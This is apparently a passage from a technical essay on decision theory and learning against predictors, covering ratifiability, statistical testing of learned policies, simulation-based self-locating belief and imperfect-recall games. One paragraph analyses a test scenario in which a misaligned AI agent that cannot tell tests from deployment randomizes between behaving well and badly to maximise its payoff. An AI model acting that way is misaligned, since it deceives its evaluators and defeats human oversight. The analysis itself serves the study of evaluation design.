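| Always fleeing (c = 0.2) | Staying, by 1.2 | Rises | Neither ratifiable nor a peak |
| Always one-boxing | Two-boxing, by 5 | Falls | Peak, not ratifiable |
| Always two-boxing | Two-boxing, by 5 | Rises | Ratifiable, not a peak |
| Always defecting against the forgetful twin | Defecting, by 2 | Falls | Ratifiable local peak |

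Testing the learner's preferences (its parameters) instead can make a bad, nearly deterministic policy look like a local optimum. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) ran exact gradient ascent in a small gridworld with one good and one mediocre goal. About a quarter of random starts led to the mediocre goal. Near one of the resulting policies, which was nearly deterministic, they found a negligible gradient and slight downward curvature in the learner's parameters.

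### Directions, starts and time

Ahmed and colleagues identify the kind of stationary point by moving the parameters a distance α both ways along a random direction and recording the two changes in the objective, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. The slope in that direction is (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)/(2α), and the curvature is (Δ⁺ + Δ⁻)/α². At a peak, both changes are negative in every direction, and at a minimum, both are positive. At a saddle point, both are positive in some directions and negative in others.

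The same comparisons work on probabilities. At the even mixture in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, moving 0.1 of probability from rock to paper, or from paper to rock, raises the return from −3 to −2.91. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same moves raise it from −2.25 to −2.16, but moving 0.05 from each to scissors lowers it to −2.63, so this policy is a saddle point.

If there are only a few actions, a tester can try every pair of them. Ahmed and colleagues warn that when there are many parameters, random directions are likely to miss some that matter.

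Local tests can't show whether a better peak exists elsewhere. Always defecting against the forgetful twin passes every local test, but a run that starts above p ≈ 0.36 reaches a better policy. If a quarter of random starts lead to another endpoint, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of eleven runs will reach it.

A logarithmic time axis helps in step 4 because each stay near a corner in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors can last about ten times as long as the one before. A plot of the last thousand rounds might show only rock. Step 1 helps check whether the run has settled there. Paper is worth 1 against an opponent who always plays rock, so a score-function learner near that corner is still moving towards paper unless it has stopped sampling paper.

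A policy that has stopped changing may still be a poor one. In Basu and colleagues' gridworld, Mandal and colleagues' retraining method changed how often the policy took each action in each state by less than 10⁻¹⁴ per iteration, but the policy's return stayed near 0.

### How many trials the tests need

A test with 5% significance has a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size δ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required sample size when each trial yields a pair of scores. For two independent samples, one adds their variances, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does in calculating the standard error of a difference. Each sample then needs

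N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ² ≈ 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ²

trials, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the rewards.

At p = 0.55 in the travel-cost game, the reward for either city has a variance of 0.2475. Detecting the action gap of 0.1 therefore takes 7.85 × 0.495/0.01, or about 390 trials per action. Running the policy unchanged for about 785 rounds gives the same power.

Comparing the returns of the best and ratifiable policies takes far more data. The returns are 0.405 and 0.400, with variances of 0.250 and 0.240, so the tester needs about 154,000 rounds of each policy. (Using 0.25 for both variances gives 157,000.)

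| Comparison | Difference | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staying and fleeing, with Death responding to p = 0.55 | 0.10 | 390 per action |
| Returns at p = 0.40 and 0.80, for the slope at 0.60 | 0.08 | 570 per policy |
| Returns at p = 0.55 and 0.65, for the slope at 0.60 | 0.02 | 9,400 per policy |
| Returns at p = 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.005 | 154,000 per policy |

Measuring the gap and the slope is a more practical way to identify the endpoint than measuring its return, especially when the travel cost c is small. The gap at the optimum is c/2, but the difference in return is only c²/8. With c = 0.02, detecting the gap takes about 39,000 trials per action, while detecting the difference in return takes about 1.6 billion rounds per policy.

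*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) stresses that finding no significant difference between two policies doesn't show that they are equally good. With 10,000 rounds of each policy, a tester would miss the difference between 0.405 and 0.400 about nine times in ten. For the same reason, no test can prove that a slope is exactly zero. But a tester at p = 0.55 can rule out larger slopes. About 2,400 rounds at each of p = 0.35 and p = 0.75 are enough to detect a slope of 0.1, the slope an ordinary decision process with the same gap would have.

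Returns are easier to compare in Bell and colleagues' example of an optimum that is not even weakly ratifiable. In the version that pays or fines the agent 25 depending on two draws from its policy, the best policy earns about 24.5 more than the ratifiable one, and about ten rounds of each policy are enough to detect the difference. Detecting the gap of 1 between the actions takes about 9,800 trials of each action, because the payments of ±25 add so much noise.

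In a simulator, reusing random numbers can remove much of this noise. If we test both actions on the same pair of draws in that example, their rewards always differ by exactly 1. *DC-Ada* (2026), which describes a method for adapting the sensors of robot teams, compares a baseline with slightly altered candidates in this way. In the travel-cost game, using the same random numbers for the man's and Death's draws at both p = 0.55 and p = 0.60 reduces the requirement from 154,000 rounds per policy to about 29,500 pairs of rounds.

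Reuse can also add noise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that reuse helps when the two outcomes are positively correlated. In the travel-cost game, sending Death to the same city for both staying and fleeing makes the outcomes negatively correlated, because the man survives exactly one of the two actions. The test then needs about 780 pairs instead of 390 separate trials per action.

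Testing more directions makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Colas and colleagues recommend a correction, such as dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests, this division raises the required number of trials by about 70%.

Claims about a learner also need several training runs, because playing more rounds with one run's final policy doesn't show where another run would end. Even several runs can be too few. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a test on five runs of each of two algorithms found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although the algorithms' true performance was the same.

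### Errors that change the result

A predictor that updates slowly can make a change look better than it is. Suppose the man moves from p = 0.55 to p = 0.60. His return rises from 0.405 to 0.410 while Death still responds to 0.55, then falls to 0.400 once Death has adjusted. Basu and colleagues likewise split a difference in return into the effect of the new policy in the old environment and the effect of the environment's shift. A tester who measures before Death has adjusted sees only the first effect and mistakes the ratifiable policy for a stationary point of J.

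*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that depend on both the current policy and their own previous state. Under its assumptions, repeatedly deploying one policy makes the environment converge to a limit. If each deployment leaves 90% of the distance to that limit, it takes 44 deployments to bring the distance below 1% of its original value. The tester should therefore keep each policy in place until repeated measurements agree.

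An entropy bonus left in the reported return can reverse the ranking of policies. With τ = 5, the even mixture in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors has a regularized return of −3 + 5 × 1.099 ≈ 2.5, while always playing rock has 0. Without the bonus, the returns are −3 and 0, so always playing rock is better. Chen and Huang avoid this confusion by plotting the return both with and without the bonus.

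Evaluating a mixed policy at temperature zero replaces it with one that always takes the most likely action. The policy p = 0.55 becomes one that always stays. The trained policy earns 0.405, but its replacement earns 0 if Death responds to the change and 0.45 if he doesn't. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each, earns about −3. At temperature zero it always plays rock and earns 0, the best possible return.

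Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise even in ordinary tests of language models. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero raises its average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Ahmed and colleagues evaluate simulated robots with the policy's noise set to zero, but no predictor in those simulations responds to the noise.

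Averaging over a cycle can produce a policy that the learner never used. For example, the score-function learner that alternates between p ≈ 0.24 and p ≈ 0.96 has an average p of 0.60, which is the ratifiable policy. Pooling its rewards by action gives about 0.18 for staying and 0.08 for fleeing, a gap of 0.1, but the actual gap is about +0.72 at one policy and −0.72 at the other. The tester should therefore look at the plot of the policy before pooling data, and measure the gap separately at each point of the cycle.

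## Whether an unratifiable optimum is a mistake

A learner at p = 0.55 in the travel-cost game has reached the best policy, but it takes the worse action 45% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent makes a mistake, and the disagreement is easiest to see when the agent acts.

Suppose the man has adopted p = 0.55 and his random draw comes up "flee". Death has already responded to 0.55, so staying is worth 0.45 and fleeing 0.35. Should the man still flee, given that he knows all this before he leaves?

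### The case for staying

A causal decision theorist tells the man to stay. Death is already in one city or the other, and nothing the man does now will change which one. A friend with the same information would also advise him to stay. If he flees, he loses 0.1 on average without improving anything he can still affect.

Richard Jeffrey reached a similar view starting from evidential decision theory, which he developed. As Khan explains, Jeffrey wanted an agent to judge acts by the beliefs it expects to have once it knows what it has decided. A man who has settled on 0.55 believes that Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, but not by enough to justify the fare. He therefore prefers staying to the mixture he has just chosen. William Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) counts mixtures among the options, so an agent can have a ratifiable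 choice even when no single act is ratifiable. In the travel-cost game that choice is 0.60, where both cities are worth 0.40, so the man has no reason to go against the draw whichever city it selects.

Deliberational theories describe how a man could reason his way to 0.60. In Skyrms's model, as Khan presents it, the agent has a probability for each of its own acts and treats that probability as evidence about the world. Deliberation raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference in expected value:

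dp/dt ∝ (value of staying) − (value of fleeing).

If the man believes that Death samples from his policy, this difference is the action gap, so deliberation settles at 0.60. James Joyce's version requires the agent to keep revising until learning the values of the acts no longer changes their probabilities. If the man stopped at 0.55, he would be ignoring information he already has.

The score-function learner follows the same difference, multiplied by a positive factor, so it has the same interior resting point. It gets there over many rounds of reward, while the deliberator gets there by thinking before a single act. The two can also end up in different places. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes a predictor whose accuracy, given any act, doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks that act is. If Death is such a predictor, with an accuracy of 0.99, the deliberator's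 probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.01 + 0.98p, and the cities look equally good at p ≈ 0.602. But a learner that faced this Death would receive an average reward of 0.01 from staying and −0.19 from fleeing, so it would learn to stay. This is because its rewards reflect the link between its act and Death's location, which the causal deliberator leaves out when it compares the acts.

Deliberation doesn't always lead evidential and causal theorists to the same answer. Simon Huttegger's model starts from evidential decision theory and lets deliberation weaken the apparent link between act and state. Khan finds that this always leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus with a cost of fleeing, the result depends on exactly how the link weakens, and the evidential deliberator often settles on one city instead of a mixture.

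### The case for fleeing

Soares and Levinstein defend a theory on which the man should obey the draw, as do Yudkowsky and Soares (2018) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. If Death's prediction depends on the same function, the output affects both the man's act and Death's location. The man then has to compare whole rules for responding to the draw:

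| When the draw says flee | Probability of staying | Return |
|---|---|---|
| He always obeys | 0.55 | 0.405 |
| He stays one time in nine | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| He always stays | 1 | 0 |

The friend's advice to stay is good only because Death hasn't taken it into account. If the man is the kind of person who would follow it, Death has responded to a different probability from the one the friend assumed.

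Causal theorists accept these returns. Gibbard and Harper answer the similar complaint about Newcomb's problem by saying that a predictor can reward irrational people, in which case their wealth is no evidence that they chose well. On this view, the fair comparison is between men in the same situation. If Death has responded to 0.55, a man who stays earns 0.45 on average, while one who follows the draw earns 0.405. The man with the policy 0.60 earns less because Death's response to his policy is less favourable.

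Defenders of the advance choice reply that a man with a settled habit of overriding the draw never meets a Death who has responded to 0.55. The reply is convincing when Death reads the final probability of each act, as he does in this model. It is weaker if the man can act out of character once without Death knowing, because he then gains 0.1. Functional decision theory also needs an account of which things depend on the agent's function. This is stipulated in the travel-cost game but not in most real situations.

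The two policies differ in expected payoff by only 0.005 here, but by about 24.5 in the game that pays or fines the agent 25 after two draws from its policy. For an agent that always takes the first action in that game, the other action would have been worse by 1 each time.

### Paying for a coin

Another argument against causal decision theory concerns the value of randomizing. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) argues that it is better to play hide-and-seek against someone who cannot predict where you will hide, and that causal decision theory implies otherwise.

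For example, suppose that in the version with the travel cost, Death foresees every ordinary decision but cannot foresee the toss of a coin that the man can use for a fee of 0.1. The coin sends him to each city half the time, so wherever Death goes, his expected payoff is 0.4 before the fee and 0.3 after it. If he decides for himself, he gets 0 by staying and −0.2 by fleeing.

Causal decision theory never recommends hiring the coin. Whatever the man believes about Death's location, his values for the two cities add up to 0.8, so he values at least one of them at 0.4 or more. The coin is worth the average of the two, which is 0.4, minus the fee.

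The dispute about 0.55 rests on the same arithmetic. If Death's response is held fixed, no mixture is better than its best component, so randomizing can help only by changing that response. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that the man can no longer change the response when he chooses. But the theorist must then also accept that the man should refuse to pay a 0.1 fee for an option that leaves those who take it at least 0.3 better off on average.

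### Is a mixture something he can choose?

Some deliberational theorists doubt that a mixture is an option. According to Khan, the agents in Skyrms's and Huttegger's models can only perform pure acts. If deliberation ends at p = 0.60, the man is undecided, and the theory doesn't specify where he should go. Joyce allows him to choose the mixture if he has a chance device that will determine his act.

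But a device usually produces an instruction, and the man can still ignore it. At 0.60 he has no reason either to obey or to ignore it, because the cities are equally good. If he breaks such ties by saving himself a ride, he always stays, and Death will be waiting. The ratifiable mixture therefore also needs something to make him follow the instruction. The need is greater at 0.55, because there he has a positive reason to disobey.

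One solution is to make the draw final. Suppose the man can lock himself into a machine that carries him to whichever city it draws, and Death reads the machine's setting afterwards. A causal theorist will then set it to 0.55, because the setting affects where Death goes. The lock is worth up to 0.005 to someone who would otherwise end up at 0.60. In the pay-or-fine game, an agent that would otherwise take the first action every time should be willing to give as much as 24.5 for such a lock.

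The timing of the prediction matters to the causal theorist. Cooper and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A commitment the agent makes as an adult doesn't affect that prediction, so causal decision theory recommends two-boxing even in advance. In such cases, "the best policy in advance" means the policy with the highest expected return conditional on the agent having that policy, whether or not adopting it would cause that return. J in the earlier calculations is also a conditional expected return in this sense.

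When no lock is available, the answer depends on what Death reads. If he reads only the setting of a random device, the man can set it to 0.55, stay regardless of the draw and earn 0.45. If Death reads what the man will finally do, the setting is irrelevant and a man who overrides the draw earns 0. In the second case, a man who decides again after the draw hasn't departed from the policy 0.55, because he never had that policy.

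### How much ratifiability should count

One possible view is that a rational choice must be ratifiable. On this view, the rational choice in the pay-or-fine game has a return of −24, and some agents have no rational choice at all, such as the man who faces a threshold Death who breaks ties with a fair coin. The requirement is also too weak to rule out some poor choices. In the coordination game that pays 2, 1 or nothing, the mixture that earns 2/3 is as ratifiable as the policy that earns 2, so we need another rule to choose between them.

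A more moderate view is that ratifiability is worth a limited sacrifice. A ratifiable policy needs no enforcement, because an agent that looks for a better act after each draw won't find one. In the travel-cost game, giving up 0.005 for that security may be sensible, especially if the agent can't bind itself. Giving up 24.5 is much harder to defend.

Functional decision theorists regard ratifiability as irrelevant once the calculation includes the predictor's dependence on the policy. If that dependence is as reliable as the model assumes, their position fits the returns best. A causal theorist can still reject it, because the theories disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it causes now or by the results of being an agent that chooses this way.

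### The man may be Death's simulation

A causal theorist could choose 0.55 without giving up causal decision theory. Suppose Death predicts the man's choice by simulating him, and goes where the simulated man goes. If the simulation reasons as the man does and neither can tell which he is, the man should consider that he may be the simulation, in which case his choice determines where Death goes.

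Cooper and colleagues first illustrate this with Newcomb's problem. An agent that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated should take one box. One-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is simulated and costs $1,000 if it is real, so the expected advantage of one-boxing is $499,500.

In the travel-cost game, suppose a man expects his other instance to choose Damascus with probability 0.55. If he is real, choosing Damascus is worth the usual 0.45 and choosing Aleppo the usual 0.35. If he is simulated and chooses Damascus, Death goes there, and the real man earns 0.8 on the 45% of occasions when he goes to Aleppo, or 0.36 on average. If he is simulated and chooses Aleppo, Death goes there instead, and the real man earns an average of 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.46.

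| Choice | If he is real | If he is simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.405 |
| Flee | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.405 |

Staying is worth 0.1 more than fleeing if the choice is real, and 0.1 less if it is simulated. With equal credence in each, both acts are worth 0.405, so the policy is ratifiable and the man has no reason to stay when the draw selects fleeing. But 0.60 is no longer ratifiable, because there the two acts are worth the same if the choice is real, and fleeing is worth 0.2 more if it is simulated.

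At any p, the simulated choice favours staying by 1 − 2p, the reaction term in the slope of J, and the real choice favours it by 1.2 − 2p, the action gap. If the man gives the two equal weight, he in effect follows half the full gradient. If he gave credence w to being the simulation, he would settle at p = 0.6 − 0.1w, which equals 0.55 only when w is 1/2.

The right credences are less obvious when Death doesn't always run a simulation. Suppose he simulates the man 80% of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise. Generalized thirding, the rule Cooper and colleagues use, makes the credence in each decision point proportional to how often the agent is expected to reach it. There is always one real choice and an average of 0.8 simulated choices, so the credence in being simulated is 0.8/1.8 = 4/9. The man then settles at 0.5625, the peak of J for this Death. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the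 chance of a simulation at 80% and divides it equally between being the real man and being the simulation. Under halfing he settles at 0.575, so whether he settles on the best policy depends on the rule he uses to form beliefs.

In a more elaborate case, each of Theodora's two decisions depends on three simulations of Dorothea, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if she is real and raises it by an average of 4F(p)p(1 − p) in each simulation, where p is her probability of cooperating and F(p) is Theodora's probability of cooperating on one occasion. She is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when six times this gain equals 2. This happens at both the best policy, p ≈ 0.88, and the worst, p ≈ 0.36. Always defecting is also ratifiable.

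### Minima and saddle points also ratify themselves

With this approach, a minimum can pass the test in other games too. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study decision trees in which an agent can't tell some of its decision points apart, for example because it has forgotten whether it has already been there, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The travel-cost game becomes such a tree if Death simulates the man. The first choice determines where Death goes, the second determines where the man goes, and the man can't tell which one he is making.

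They prove that a policy is an equilibrium of causal decision theory with generalized thirding exactly when it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the advance return. For one decision, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker condition is the slope condition, the first of the two conditions for a peak on the simplex.

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the return with respect to an action's probability equals the expected number of times the agent faces the decision, multiplied by the action's causal value. In the travel-cost game at 0.55, the agent faces the decision twice and each city has a causal value of 0.405, so both slopes are 0.81.

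The theorem doesn't require the second condition, on curvature, so the saddle point (1/2, 1/2, 0) counts as an equilibrium in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. If the agent is real, rock is worth −5 and paper 0.5. If it is the simulation that sets the opponent's move, rock is worth 0.5 and paper −5. Both moves average −2.25 across the two cases, so the agent sees no reason to change, although always playing rock would earn 0. The even mixture of all three moves, which earns −3, is an equilibrium for the same reason.

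A causal agent considers changing one choice at a time, so it can miss a gain that requires changing two. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the agent can earn 5 only by taking action L at one decision point and R at the next, which it can't distinguish from the first. If it always takes a third action, C, it earns 0. Changing only one of the two actions can't earn the 5, so always taking C is an equilibrium. But if the agent moves a probability of ε from C to an even mixture of L and R, its expected payoff is 5(ε/2)², which is positive.

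An evidential agent assumes that any change it makes applies at every decision point it can't tell apart from the current one. If it forms its beliefs by a rule called generalized double halving, every best policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. When there is only one kind of decision and the agent always faces it, as in Death in Damascus, the evidential equilibria are exactly the best policies.

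*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends these concepts to several players. With more than one player, a game in which players forget may have no Nash equilibrium. In one example, a football player must choose the same direction twice to score, but forgets the first choice before making the second. A causal equilibrium is easier to obtain, because each decision point only has to satisfy the first-order condition.

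### Computing the equilibria

Because the causal test is weak, equilibria are easier to find than the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that finding the best policy in an imperfect-recall problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. But any method that reliably climbs the full gradient can look for a causal equilibrium.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on 61 problems. In some, an agent has to find the members of hidden groups without remembering unsuitable candidates. Others are random decision trees. A third class concerns testing AI agents in simulation. The agent is deployed only if it behaves well in every test, and it can't tell tests from deployment.

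In one of these, a misaligned agent earns 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Suppose the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. If g is the probability of behaving well, the return is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

This peaks at about 2.43, when g ≈ 0.55, so the best policy behaves well more than half the time, even though behaving badly is worth 9 more once the agent is deployed. Always behaving badly earns 2. Both that policy and the one at the minimum, g ≈ 0.02, are causal equilibria.

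The researchers compared gradient methods with regret matching, an algorithm common in poker programs. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the policy, here using the slopes g as payoffs, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In the travel-cost game, a run starting from a fair coin moves to p = 1, then to 0.056, 0.553 and 0.551, so it is close to the optimum after three updates, with no step size to set.

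The table gives results for five of the eight methods. Gurobi is a commercial solver that searches for the best policy and proves that its answer is optimal. The other methods look only for a first-order point, and each run was limited to 6,000 iterations and usually to four hours.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
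| Projected gradient | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms common gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Their results clearly support this for ordinary projected gradient. The comparison is closer with AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes. It converged on more problems than regret matching and was sometimes faster, but it had an advantage because the researchers tried 27 parameter settings on each problem and reported the fastest. Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero, ranked best on average for speed.

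The first-order methods reached the optimum on the problems in the paper's main table that Gurobi solved completely. But on a random problem with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while the first-order methods stopped at 0.65 or less. The researchers also constructed a problem in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods converge to an arbitrarily poor equilibrium. The methods all calculate exact slopes from the decision tree, so the results are weak evidence about learners that have to estimate slopes from rewards.

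### Where the simulation argument stops working

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to predictors that run no simulations. If Death reads the man's probabilities directly, the man can still form beliefs as if Death had drawn samples. The number of imagined samples is chosen to reproduce the slope of Death's response at the current policy. This gives the same first-order points and works for any differentiable response, including a square root.

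But other beliefs give the same balance. If we add a simulation that Death ignores, the man's credence in being real falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the balance stays at 0.55. So when there is no actual simulation, the credences look more like a device for recovering the gradient than a discovery about who the man is. Cooper and colleagues offer a reason to take the credences seriously, which is that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. A causal theorist who thinks that identity depends on more than behaviour can reject this.

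The extension also has to represent the predictor as responding to sampled actions. If the imagined agent instead chooses a whole policy and the predictor's rule applies to that policy, the best policy can again be unratifiable, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game about boxes.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, for some predictors with discontinuous responses, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. A theory is reasonable here if, under it, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to situations that can't occur.

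A simple example is a threshold Death who breaks ties by going to Aleppo. The best policy is still p = 1/2. If the man is real, Death is certainly in Aleppo, so staying is better by 1.2. If he is part of Death's prediction, his choice makes no difference, because the even mixture earns the same wherever Death is. Staying is therefore better for him if he has any nonzero credence that he is real.

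The argument also requires the real man and the simulation to randomize independently. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in the box that its simulation of the agent did not choose. If the simulation chose neither, the money is in a random box. With independent draws, choosing each box half the time earns $0.50 on average. If the draws always match, any box the agent opens is empty, so the best policy is to choose neither. But an agent that follows this policy prefers to pay. If it is real, it can pay $1 for a box worth $1.50 on average, and if it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference.

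The same thing happens when Death knows the man's random seed. Always staying is then the best policy, but it isn't ratifiable. With Death in Damascus, the real man would gain 0.8 by fleeing. The simulated man would gain 1 by fleeing, because that would send Death to Aleppo while the real man stayed at home.

Finally, the man must be unable to tell that he is real. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Once a causal agent can tell from its shoes which twin it is, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Similarly, if Death's simulations never feel a camel's reins, a man who feels them knows he is real and is again choosing between 0.45 and 0.35.
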